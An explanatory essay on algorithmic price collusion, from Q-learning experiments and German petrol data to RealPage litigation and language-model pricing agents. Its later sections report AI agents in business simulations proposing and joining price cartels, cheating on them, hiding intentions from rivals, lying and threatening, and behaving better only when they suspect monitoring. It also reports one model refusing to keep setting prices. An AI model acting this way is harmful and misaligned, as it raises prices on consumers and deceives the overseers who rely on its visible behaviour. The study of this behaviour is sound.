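Even if some Q-learning programs do collude, there are several reasons to doubt that firms could make them do so in real markets. One is that the programs may learn too slowly. In a typical setting, those of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes.

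The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that the programs learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to a firm's objective. With δ at 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth less than 1% of a profit now, so the gains after 850,000 rounds are worth practically nothing. A real firm that reprices every five minutes would presumably care about next month, so its δ would be much closer to 1. But Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain eventually falls as δ approaches 1, because Q-learning works badly at such values.

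They point out that profits begin to rise well before the programs settle, and that firms could train programs in a simulation first. To test whether such training would carry over, they swapped partners between settled pairs and let learning continue. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that is still tens of thousands of rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no recovery with learning off, and the average on their price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In simulation, the programs mostly learn how to deal with one particular partner.

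Prices can stay high while pricing programs learn slowly. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied other common learning methods in a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller. Pairs of methods that did not work out what other prices would have earned took a median of 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices.

Real sellers also have far more than 15 prices to choose from. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested finer grids but kept training at two million rounds, and their price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37%.

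This comparison varies the amount of learning along with the number of prices. A table for 100 prices has a million cells, so two million rounds allow only about two updates per cell, and the values may have barely changed from where they started. In the original design, each table starts with the profits a program would earn against a rival that chooses prices at random. These starting values favour a price of about 1.58, or 0.23 on the price index, which is almost exactly where the programs with the finest grids ended up. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same starting values, those prices reflect the initial table and have little to do with collusion.

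Another practical problem is that the sellers must choose matching software. In the standard experiment, both use the same method, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. *Artificial Collusion* argues that so much coordination suggests an explicit agreement, and that a firm has little reason to join in, since Q-learning did worse than the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found that it is hard for all sellers to earn supracompetitive profits when their programs start out different. A shared supplier could solve this by selling every firm the same trained program.

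Calvano and colleagues found that the programs still colluded when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, with the profit gain falling only from 85% to 71%. But they acknowledge that collusion may be easier between programs of the same type. They also found that a rival that randomly enters and leaves the market lowers the gain to less than 60% and often makes undercutting profitable.

It is also unclear how many firms use Q-learning to set prices, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that it is widespread. Prices at petrol stations that have adopted pricing software are a better guide to real markets. Language models may also avoid the problem of long training. Garra (2026) reports in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that Fish and colleagues put language models into this same duopoly and obtained supracompetitive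 prices within 300 rounds.

### Alternating moves, auctions and other learning methods

The results also depend on the rules of the market. Calvano and colleagues had both sellers in their duopoly set prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had them take turns, so that each price stayed fixed while the rival responded. With few available prices, the programs often reached collusive equilibria. As the number of prices grew, they increasingly settled into price cycles that still averaged above the competitive level. Committing to a price for a while can make coordination easier, but Calvano and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for software that can reprice almost instantly.

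In an auction, bidders collude by keeping their bids low. Suppose two advertisers each value a slot at 10, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Competition pushes both bids close to 10 and leaves almost no profit. If both bid 2 and a coin toss breaks the tie, each earns 4 on average. An advertiser that bids 3 instead wins for certain and earns 7. If that bid ends the arrangement for good, staying at 2 is worthwhile when 4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ 0.43. Garra notes that Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022) found collusion among Q-learning programs in auctions of this type. As in the pricing game, the low bids may come from a threat or from a failure to learn that a higher bid would earn more.

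Learning methods other than Q-learning often reach competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in every pairing over 10 million rounds. One method, UCB, tends to choose the price with the best plausible profit, and so favours prices it has tried less often. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, while five of the seven with UCB ended there. When UCB played against itself, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. UCB learns only from its own profits and keeps no record of its rival's prices, so it has no rule for punishing a rival that undercuts it.

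## Pricing software in real markets and the law

German petrol retailing is one of the few real markets where economists have looked for the laboratory result. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government office, which shares the prices with apps and websites. The government was worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest station. But the reports also let each station see its rivals' prices immediately, which makes it easier to retaliate against a price cut.

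### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how gas stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record lists the stations that use the software, so the economists inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices. Two of the four, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article with the same title.

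They tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

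Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, for instance because ambitious managers both buy software and run better stations. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may help pay for software at all its stations, whatever their managers are like. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate would be wrong if head offices changed their pricing in some other way at the same time.

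Margins did not rise at stations that were alone in their postcode area. They should have risen there too if the software raised margins by predicting demand better, without affecting competition. Some of these stations probably compete with one just across the boundary, but that would tend to hide a difference between stations with and without local rivals, so it doesn't explain the difference the economists found.

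In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. In an earlier draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, where both stations in a two-station market adopted. They used three measures of behaviour to detect adoption in that draft, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and found that margins rose 9% overall. The average effect evidently depends on how one detects adoption, but in both versions margins stayed flat when only some rivals had the software.

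The economists could not see which program any station used or how it worked. They found that once all stations in a market had adopted such programs, a station was more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to respond to a rival's price rise. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs. The economists see this delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude tacitly.

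A simpler explanation than software learning to collude is that a vendor wrote a rule that matches every price cut, and managers took a year to trust it. Programs as slow as those of Calvano and colleagues are unlikely to have learned to collude within a year, though petrol software may be faster because, as Clark and Ershov explain, it first trains on past prices and sales. Answering a price cut with another cut isn't clear evidence of collusion either, because stations also do this in an ordinary price war. Researchers would need access to the software to make one program undercut another and check whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable.

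Some rivals may also have used the same product, since one vendor, a2i Systems, had many customers in Germany. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software to find out.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

On Amazon, sellers of the same product share one page, and most purchases go to the seller Amazon features there, usually the cheapest. Many sellers use repricing tools, which follow simple rules such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival, but never go below $12".

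These tools lowered prices at first. In Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, firms that started using one cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

Tool makers then added a "resetting" rule. Suppose two sellers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $12. A program with the new rule then raises its price to $20. The rival's program, set to stay one cent below, moves to $19.99, and the two start undercutting each other again. If the price falls at a steady pace, it averages about $16, whereas without the reset it would have stayed at $12. Amazon and another seller once went through such a cycle on a running shoe in under two hours, and the other seller's margin averaged about 35% even though both were selling the same shoe.

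Musolff found that when a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. That is about enough to undo the earlier fall, though the two estimates come from different sets of markets. Resetting was rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. But his model suggests that it could spread, and the average price over a cycle would then be the monopoly price.

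A resetting program works because the rival's program follows a fixed rule. It does not need to learn or make threats, unlike Q-learning programs that reward high prices and punish low ones.

### High prices from speed and commitment

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that one seller can raise prices on its own if its program reacts quickly and keeps to a fixed rule. For example, suppose sellers A and B compete in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the monopoly price is 1.925. A's program instantly matches whatever B charges, and B cares only about its profit today.

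If B cut its price from 1.925 to 1.662, it would earn 0.412 against a rival that was slow to respond. But A matches the cut before any buyer can switch, so B would earn only 0.293. At 1.925 it earns 0.338, the most it can get. B therefore chooses the monopoly price, even though it gives no weight to future profits and has no agreement with A.

A can earn more with a harsher rule. Its program could charge 1.662 as long as B charges 1.925, and drop to its cost of 1 if B charges anything else. B earns 0.201 if it charges 1.925 and at most about 0.07 if it doesn't. When B complies, A earns 0.412, more than the 0.338 it would get from perfect collusion, while B earns less than it would under ordinary competition.

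A would be tempted to break either rule, because when B charges 1.925, A earns less by matching that price than by undercutting it, and nothing by selling at cost. B might not believe a manager who made such a threat, but a program follows its rule until someone changes it. Brown and MacKay's simulations suggest that a rival that learns by trial and error would quickly come to accept such terms.

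Brown and MacKay's earlier model, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), also produces higher prices without collusion when firms can reprice at different speeds. Of five large online retailers whose prices they collected, two could change prices every hour, one every day and two only once a week.

This explanation does not fit the petrol data well. If one fast program were enough to raise margins, they should have risen where only one of two stations adopted the software, but they did not. The explanation fits Amazon better, where a single seller can start a price reset that its rivals follow.

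### Job advertisements and markups

Job advertisements give some evidence of how common AI pricing is across industries, which studies of one industry don't show. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched US job advertisements for those that mention pricing and require AI skills. These made up 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010, 1.61% in 2021 and 1.34% in early 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* puts the share at about 3% in 2025.

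Firms that advertised AI pricing jobs increased their markups (prices relative to costs) faster than other firms between 2010 and 2023. Their sales and employment also grew faster, and they were already larger and more productive in 2010, so AI pricing may not have caused the difference. Adams and colleagues can explain the pattern with a model of a single monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay, so higher markups are poor evidence of collusion.

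Their measure also misses firms that buy pricing software from a vendor without hiring anyone, such as a small petrol station using an off-the-shelf product. The figures are therefore weak evidence about markets where rivals might collude through shared software.

### RealPage and rivals that share a vendor

In the examples so far, each seller could have had its own program, with no contact between sellers except through prices. Rivals that buy pricing software from the same vendor may also be sharing information through that vendor. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes.

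RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords enter their rents and occupancy rates, and renters allege that the software used this private information to advise competing landlords. A landlord that knows its competitors have few empty flats has less reason to fear that they will cut rents. A vendor may also gain from recommending high prices, since it can charge more for software that raises its customers' profits.

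Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023 (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 companies will pay $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report based on Bloomberg's. The companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements do not cover RealPage, and the renters' case against it continues.

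RealPage has settled with the US Department of Justice. Under the terms announced in November 2025, its software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train on private data only if it is at least 12 months old. But *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 1 October that a federal court in North Carolina had refused to dismiss several states' claims in the same case. A separate suit by the District of Columbia no longer has its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

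### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two sellers that watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own have not made a contract or joined a conspiracy. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that this behavior, known as tacit collusion, is "not in itself unlawful". Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the programs then keep prices high.

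Courts look for communication partly because high prices have many possible causes and the pricing rule a manager has in mind is hard to prove. They would also struggle to write an order against tacit collusion, since they can't sensibly tell a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

Plaintiffs have more grounds for a claim when competitors share a pricing vendor, but US courts disagree about which legal standard applies. Some treat the arrangement as illegal "per se", which means that plaintiffs need not show that it harmed competition, while others apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm against the benefits. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, a summary of an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that courts have been more receptive to claims when competitors pooled confidential data and received specific price recommendations than when the software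 used public data or a firm's own. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, for example, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

Some states have gone further. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners, and RealPage sued to block the law a month later. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also lets plaintiffs bring a case under California's antitrust law without first offering facts that tend to rule out independent behaviour. Both states' laws concern tools that several competitors use, so they do not cover firms that each train their own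 program.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies through the system that it would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that judges may presume that an agency took part if it knew of the message and did not distance itself. Firms may still adapt independently to their rivals' behavior, and programs that learn to do so by themselves are probably legal under Article 101.

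In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two legal changes if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. Firms that break competition law could be required to prove that their algorithms played no part, and software suppliers could also become liable.

Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, is more optimistic about extending the law, because a court can test a program to learn its rule for reacting to rivals. The court can then order the firm to stop using that rule, without setting the firm's prices. This could work well for a resetting rule on Amazon, which anyone can read. It would be harder with Q-learning, where researchers who had every program's full table still disagreed about whether the programs punished undercutting. It may be harder still with language models, whose behaviour depends partly on a prompt written in ordinary words.

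Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that retaliate against rivals' price cuts in order to keep prices high. It is difficult to do this without also flagging programs that cut prices only to win customers back.

Even a perfect test for collusion would miss the harm that Brown and MacKay describe. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) makes this point to lawyers, arguing that one firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market. Limiting how often firms may change prices would remove the advantage of speed without requiring proof of an agreement, but it would also delay price cuts.

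## Language-model pricing agents

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of their market, so they need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price. A language model's training data includes a great deal about pricing, and a shop owner can describe the job in a few sentences and have the model set prices the same day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such agents also keep prices high. They ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, and their revised version of August 2026 includes a check on a newer model.

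### Two prompts in one market

Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning programs, where the Nash price is 1.473 and a price of 1.925 maximizes the sellers' joint profit. They had 100 potential buyers per round. In some runs they multiplied every sum of money by 3.2 or 10, in case the models treat large and small prices differently, but all prices here are on the original scale.

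Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before setting a price, an agent received its cost per unit, both sellers' prices from the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received two short files it had written in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote the files and chose a price. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and it could not send messages.

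The files matter because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. In a simpler test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers emptied them after every round. The researchers also tried five models with a single seller, and used GPT-4 for the main results because it was the only one that found the best price in every run. Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices in two of its three runs.

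The researchers gave the agents one of two prompts. Both prompts tell the agents to make the user's long-run profit their top priority and to experiment with many pricing strategies. The first, which I'll call the profit prompt, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability".

The second, the undercutting prompt, invites risky or aggressive experiments and includes a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

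Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each prompt and averaged the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.689, about 48% of the way from the Nash price to the price that maximizes joint profit. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above 1.925, and profits came close to those of a monopolist. GPT-4 agents reached these prices within 300 rounds.

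The agents already knew the information in the reminder about lower prices. When the researchers asked new agents whether undercutting a rival usually sells more, all 20 with the profit prompt and all 20 with the undercutting prompt answered yes. The reminder apparently changed what the agents paid attention to.

A similar change in the prompt's emphasis affected profits in auctions where two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value per round, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. An owner who isn't trying to fix prices could easily write any of these prompts.

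In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a newer reasoning model can also keep prices well above the Nash level. The average profit per seller was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.8 at the joint-profit price. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, they would have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, rounds or sellers. They tested only the profit prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

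Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found weaker effects. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the joint-profit price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price fell slightly below the Nash price. High prices in this market therefore depend on the model as well as the prompt.

### Whether fear of a price war keeps prices high

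These high prices, like those set by Q-learning programs, could come from tacit collusion or from poor learning. Researchers cannot read a language model's strategy from a table, as they can with a Q-learning program, so Fish and colleagues looked for signs of retaliation in the agents' prices and written plans.

For the prices, they fitted the equation

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

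with a separate constant for each run. A positive b means that an agent tends to lower its price after its rival does, and a positive a means that the change lasts for several rounds. Garra fitted the same equation to the DeepSeek agents.

| Agents | a (own last price) | b (rival's last price) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
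| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

Fish and colleagues interpret the GPT-4 figures as consistent with reward and punishment, since the agents with higher prices also responded more strongly to their rivals. But sellers that care only about today's profit also follow each other's prices. In this market, a seller's best price for a single round falls from 1.662 to 1.473 as its rival's price falls from 1.925 to 1.473, or about 0.042 for every 0.10 the rival cuts. This is four times the response of the GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt.

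The measured response is also too weak to deter much undercutting. A seller that undercuts from 1.925 to 1.662 for one round gains about 0.074 per potential buyer. If its rival reacts as strongly as in the first row of the table, the rival's price cuts cost the seller only about 0.026 over all the following rounds. The agents might react much more harshly to a large cut than to the small price changes that make up most of the data. Forcing one agent to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, would test this directly.

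Garra's results also weaken the link between retaliation and high prices. The DeepSeek agents with the undercutting prompt responded most strongly to their rivals, yet they had the lower prices.

The written plans offer better evidence. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of those 221. However, the model might have made the same decisions without writing a plan.

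To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to just before a particular round, deleted one agent's insights, and replaced its plans with a single sentence from another plan, such as a warning against drastic price drops that could start a price war. The agent then set its price again with the same market history, and the researchers compared this price with the original.

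The researchers replaced the agents' insights with each of three sentences about price wars in turn, for both agents in all 42 runs and in each of rounds 2 to 13. The 3,024 new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. The researchers then did the same with four sentences about undercutting, and the resulting 4,032 prices were on average 0.038 lower than the originals. Deleting the insights cannot explain both results, because they deleted them in both tests and the prices moved in opposite directions.

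| Implanted sentences | Change with the profit prompt | Change with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each kind of sentence had more effect on agents whose prompt had not already pushed them in that direction. This suggests that agents with the profit prompt were inclined to avoid price wars even when their plans did not mention them.

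Implantation is good evidence that what an agent writes affects its next price, but it does not show that fear of retaliation accounts for most of the high prices. The largest increase, 0.058, is about a quarter of the 0.216 by which agents with the undercutting prompt exceeded the Nash price, though a change repeated over many rounds could add up. The measured retaliation was mild, so each agent may also have overestimated how the other would respond. If so, prices were high partly because of that mistake, and a seller that carefully tested a lower price could break the pattern.

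### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by each leaving some products to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this with two firms and two goods. Each firm decides how much of each good to produce, and the market sets the price at

price = 100 − total quantity / 2.

Suppose firm A pays 40 per unit to make the first good and 50 to make the second, while firm B's costs are the reverse. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both firms make both goods. Buyers get about 73 units of each at a price of 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, and makes 60 units of it, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

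If Firm B returned to the first good, its best choice for one round would be to produce 20 units, which would earn it an extra 200. If the firms then went back to the Nash equilibrium permanently, Firm B would lose 356 in every later round. Staying out is worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least 0.36, so the threat can deter Firm B even if it is not very patient.

Lin and colleagues ran the market for 50 rounds without telling the agents how many there would be. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each against a copy of itself. Many models divided the market, but only a few also restricted production enough to harm buyers. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm ended up with a whole market. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, fell to about 73% of its level in the Nash equilibrium, compared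 with 67% under full monopoly.

Specialising is partly efficient here because each firm makes the good it can produce more cheaply. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm already has 64% of the market for that good. But a GPT-4.1 run with costs of 49 and 50 ended in the same kind of division, so cost differences don't fully explain the specialisation.

The agents never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have raised their profits in the short run. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents understood that a return would provoke retaliation. A simpler explanation is that each agent wrote a plan to concentrate on one good and kept following it without testing the other good again. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by putting one firm back into the market it had left and watching whether the other retaliates.

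### Agents that can talk

Sellers' agents will often be able to message each other, which makes an explicit agreement easy to reach. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game, gave each the same wholesale price of 10, and had each maximise its own profit. With a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

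When the agents had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Whether it is collusion depends on the price they matched, which Anthropic's account does not give. Identical sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, but that price would be close to 10.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests whether agents also make such agreements while running a whole business. Its Vending-Bench gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending-machine business for one year and scores it only on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent runs a business alone in the main version, and the headline score is the average of five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

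Many press reports of summer 2026 confused the solo and Arena versions. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over its five solo runs, topping the leaderboard. In the Arena round of 24 July it came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) described the $11,182 as the result of "competitive" operation, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) contains the same mistake. Readers could easily conclude that collusion produced the record, but Opus 5 had no rivals to collude with in those runs.

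Price-fixing in the Arena dates to at least February 2026. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Claude World, an unsigned summary site, adds that the model recruited all three rivals.

Later Claude models did not improve steadily. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

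NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that the model called price-fixing illegal and unethical "even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". In one case, the model publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching prices without an agreement is usually legal, and an investigator who read only the emails would see that the model had refused to join the cartel.

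Anthropic attributes Claude's lies and threats in the Arena to a combination of two kinds of training, a combination it did not use for Opus 4.8. This may explain price-fixing too. Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels, which fits the explanation, but it still formed some, and the explanation is more about deception and threats than price-fixing. Another possible reason for the improvement is that the model suspected someone was watching. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes it as "Scared of getting caught", and an agent that behaves well for that reason might not do so where it expects no oversight.

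The agents in the July round also broke their agreements. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one case. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. TechFeed counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

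Sol's move is a small example of the prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that agents willing to form a cartel may be just as willing to cheat on it. Customers gained little in this case, since they still paid 64 cents above cost. Cartels that form by email would at least be easier to prosecute than silent price matching.

These rounds are sandbox tests with few runs, in which only money counted. They show that models from several companies will propose or join a cartel when the opportunity arises, but not how often agents with ordinary instructions and a real owner would do so.

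### How easily high prices break down

Explicit or tacit collusion becomes harder to maintain as the number of sellers grows. Suppose n identical sellers share a monopoly profit equally, and buyers always choose the cheapest. A seller that undercuts slightly takes nearly the whole profit for one round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost from then on. Keeping the price high is worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and about 0.88 for eight.

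*Collusion* among language-model agents also weakens with numbers.

The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) used agents based on a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and included ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average round at which lasting collusion began |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 rounds |

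These agents were designed to be patient, so the failure with five sellers probably came less from undervaluing future profits than from the difficulty of getting everyone to the same price. With five sellers, there is a greater chance that one will try a lower price, which can lead the others to cut theirs. The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's test, in which groups of up to eight matched prices, but Anthropic did not use this small model, and its agents could coordinate through a public list of offers.

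In theory, patience should matter a great deal, and Q-learning programs did price more competitively when future profits counted for little. Fish and colleagues tried to make their agents less patient with a version of their undercutting prompt stating that sooner profits are always better than later ones. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 compared with 1.689 under the original prompt. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. This is a weak test of patience, because an agent with δ at 0.95 also prefers sooner profits but would still have good reason to avoid a price war.

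Noise made little difference in the same market. Fish and colleagues varied demand randomly between rounds and warned the agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Both prompts still led to supracompetitive prices. But the variation was small, and the agents could see each other's exact prices. Noise is a bigger obstacle to keeping prices high when a seller has to guess from its own sales whether a rival has secretly cut its price or demand has fallen.

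Prices also stayed high when one seller had a better product, and when the two agents had different prompts. When the prompts differed, the agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but it still charged more and earned less than its rival. Owners who compare their results with competitors' may therefore move towards prompts that encourage undercutting.

How a firm uses a model to set prices can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller and ordinary learning programs usually end up pricing near cost. In one, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agent reads the raw price history and names one price every round. In the other, it reads a summary every 25 rounds and assigns a probability to each price on a list, such as 60% to 1.50, 30% to 1.40 and 10%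 to 1.60. A program then uses these probabilities to draw a price for each of the next 25 rounds.

Agents that named a price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves, even in this very competitive market. Agents that gave probabilities drifted towards the Nash price, probably because they cannot respond to a price cut until their next turn, and because a rival that sees random prices cannot easily tell a deliberate signal from a random draw. But the set-ups differ in several ways, so this comparison cannot show which difference matters most.

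Calling a model once every 25 rounds is much cheaper, so sellers of low-value goods might choose that set-up. But a market with mixed set-ups may not be competitive. In some of these markets, an agent that named single prices kept its price high while its rival learned to charge slightly less. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. This pattern resembles the resetting rules on Amazon, but nobody had programmed it.

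Language-model agents can also raise prices when competing with simpler software. The agents quickly found that if they set a high price, programs that always undercut would raise theirs too. They also made money by undercutting learning programs that were still exploring, but this advantage largely disappeared when the programs could work out what every price would have earned. Tests in which every seller runs the same agent can miss both effects.

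### Whether instructions are enough

The simplest remedy would be to tell agents not to collude. Two studies from 2026 compared this with remedies that change what the agents earn.

Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 agents a warning that someone was monitoring the market. In a second test, a simulated regulator deducted expected damages from their profits, using the formula

profit the agent sees = profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge.

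The chance of detection rises as the average price climbs above the Nash level, and the overcharge builds up for as long as a firm keeps its price above that level. The agents knew nothing about the regulator and saw only that high prices earned less than expected. In a third test, Garra added another seller that chose prices at random around the old Nash price of 1.47. The table shows how far prices moved from the Nash price (0) toward the joint-profit price (1). Each figure averages seven runs, and the last row uses benchmarks adjusted for the extra seller.

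| Remedy | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Profit-prompt runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

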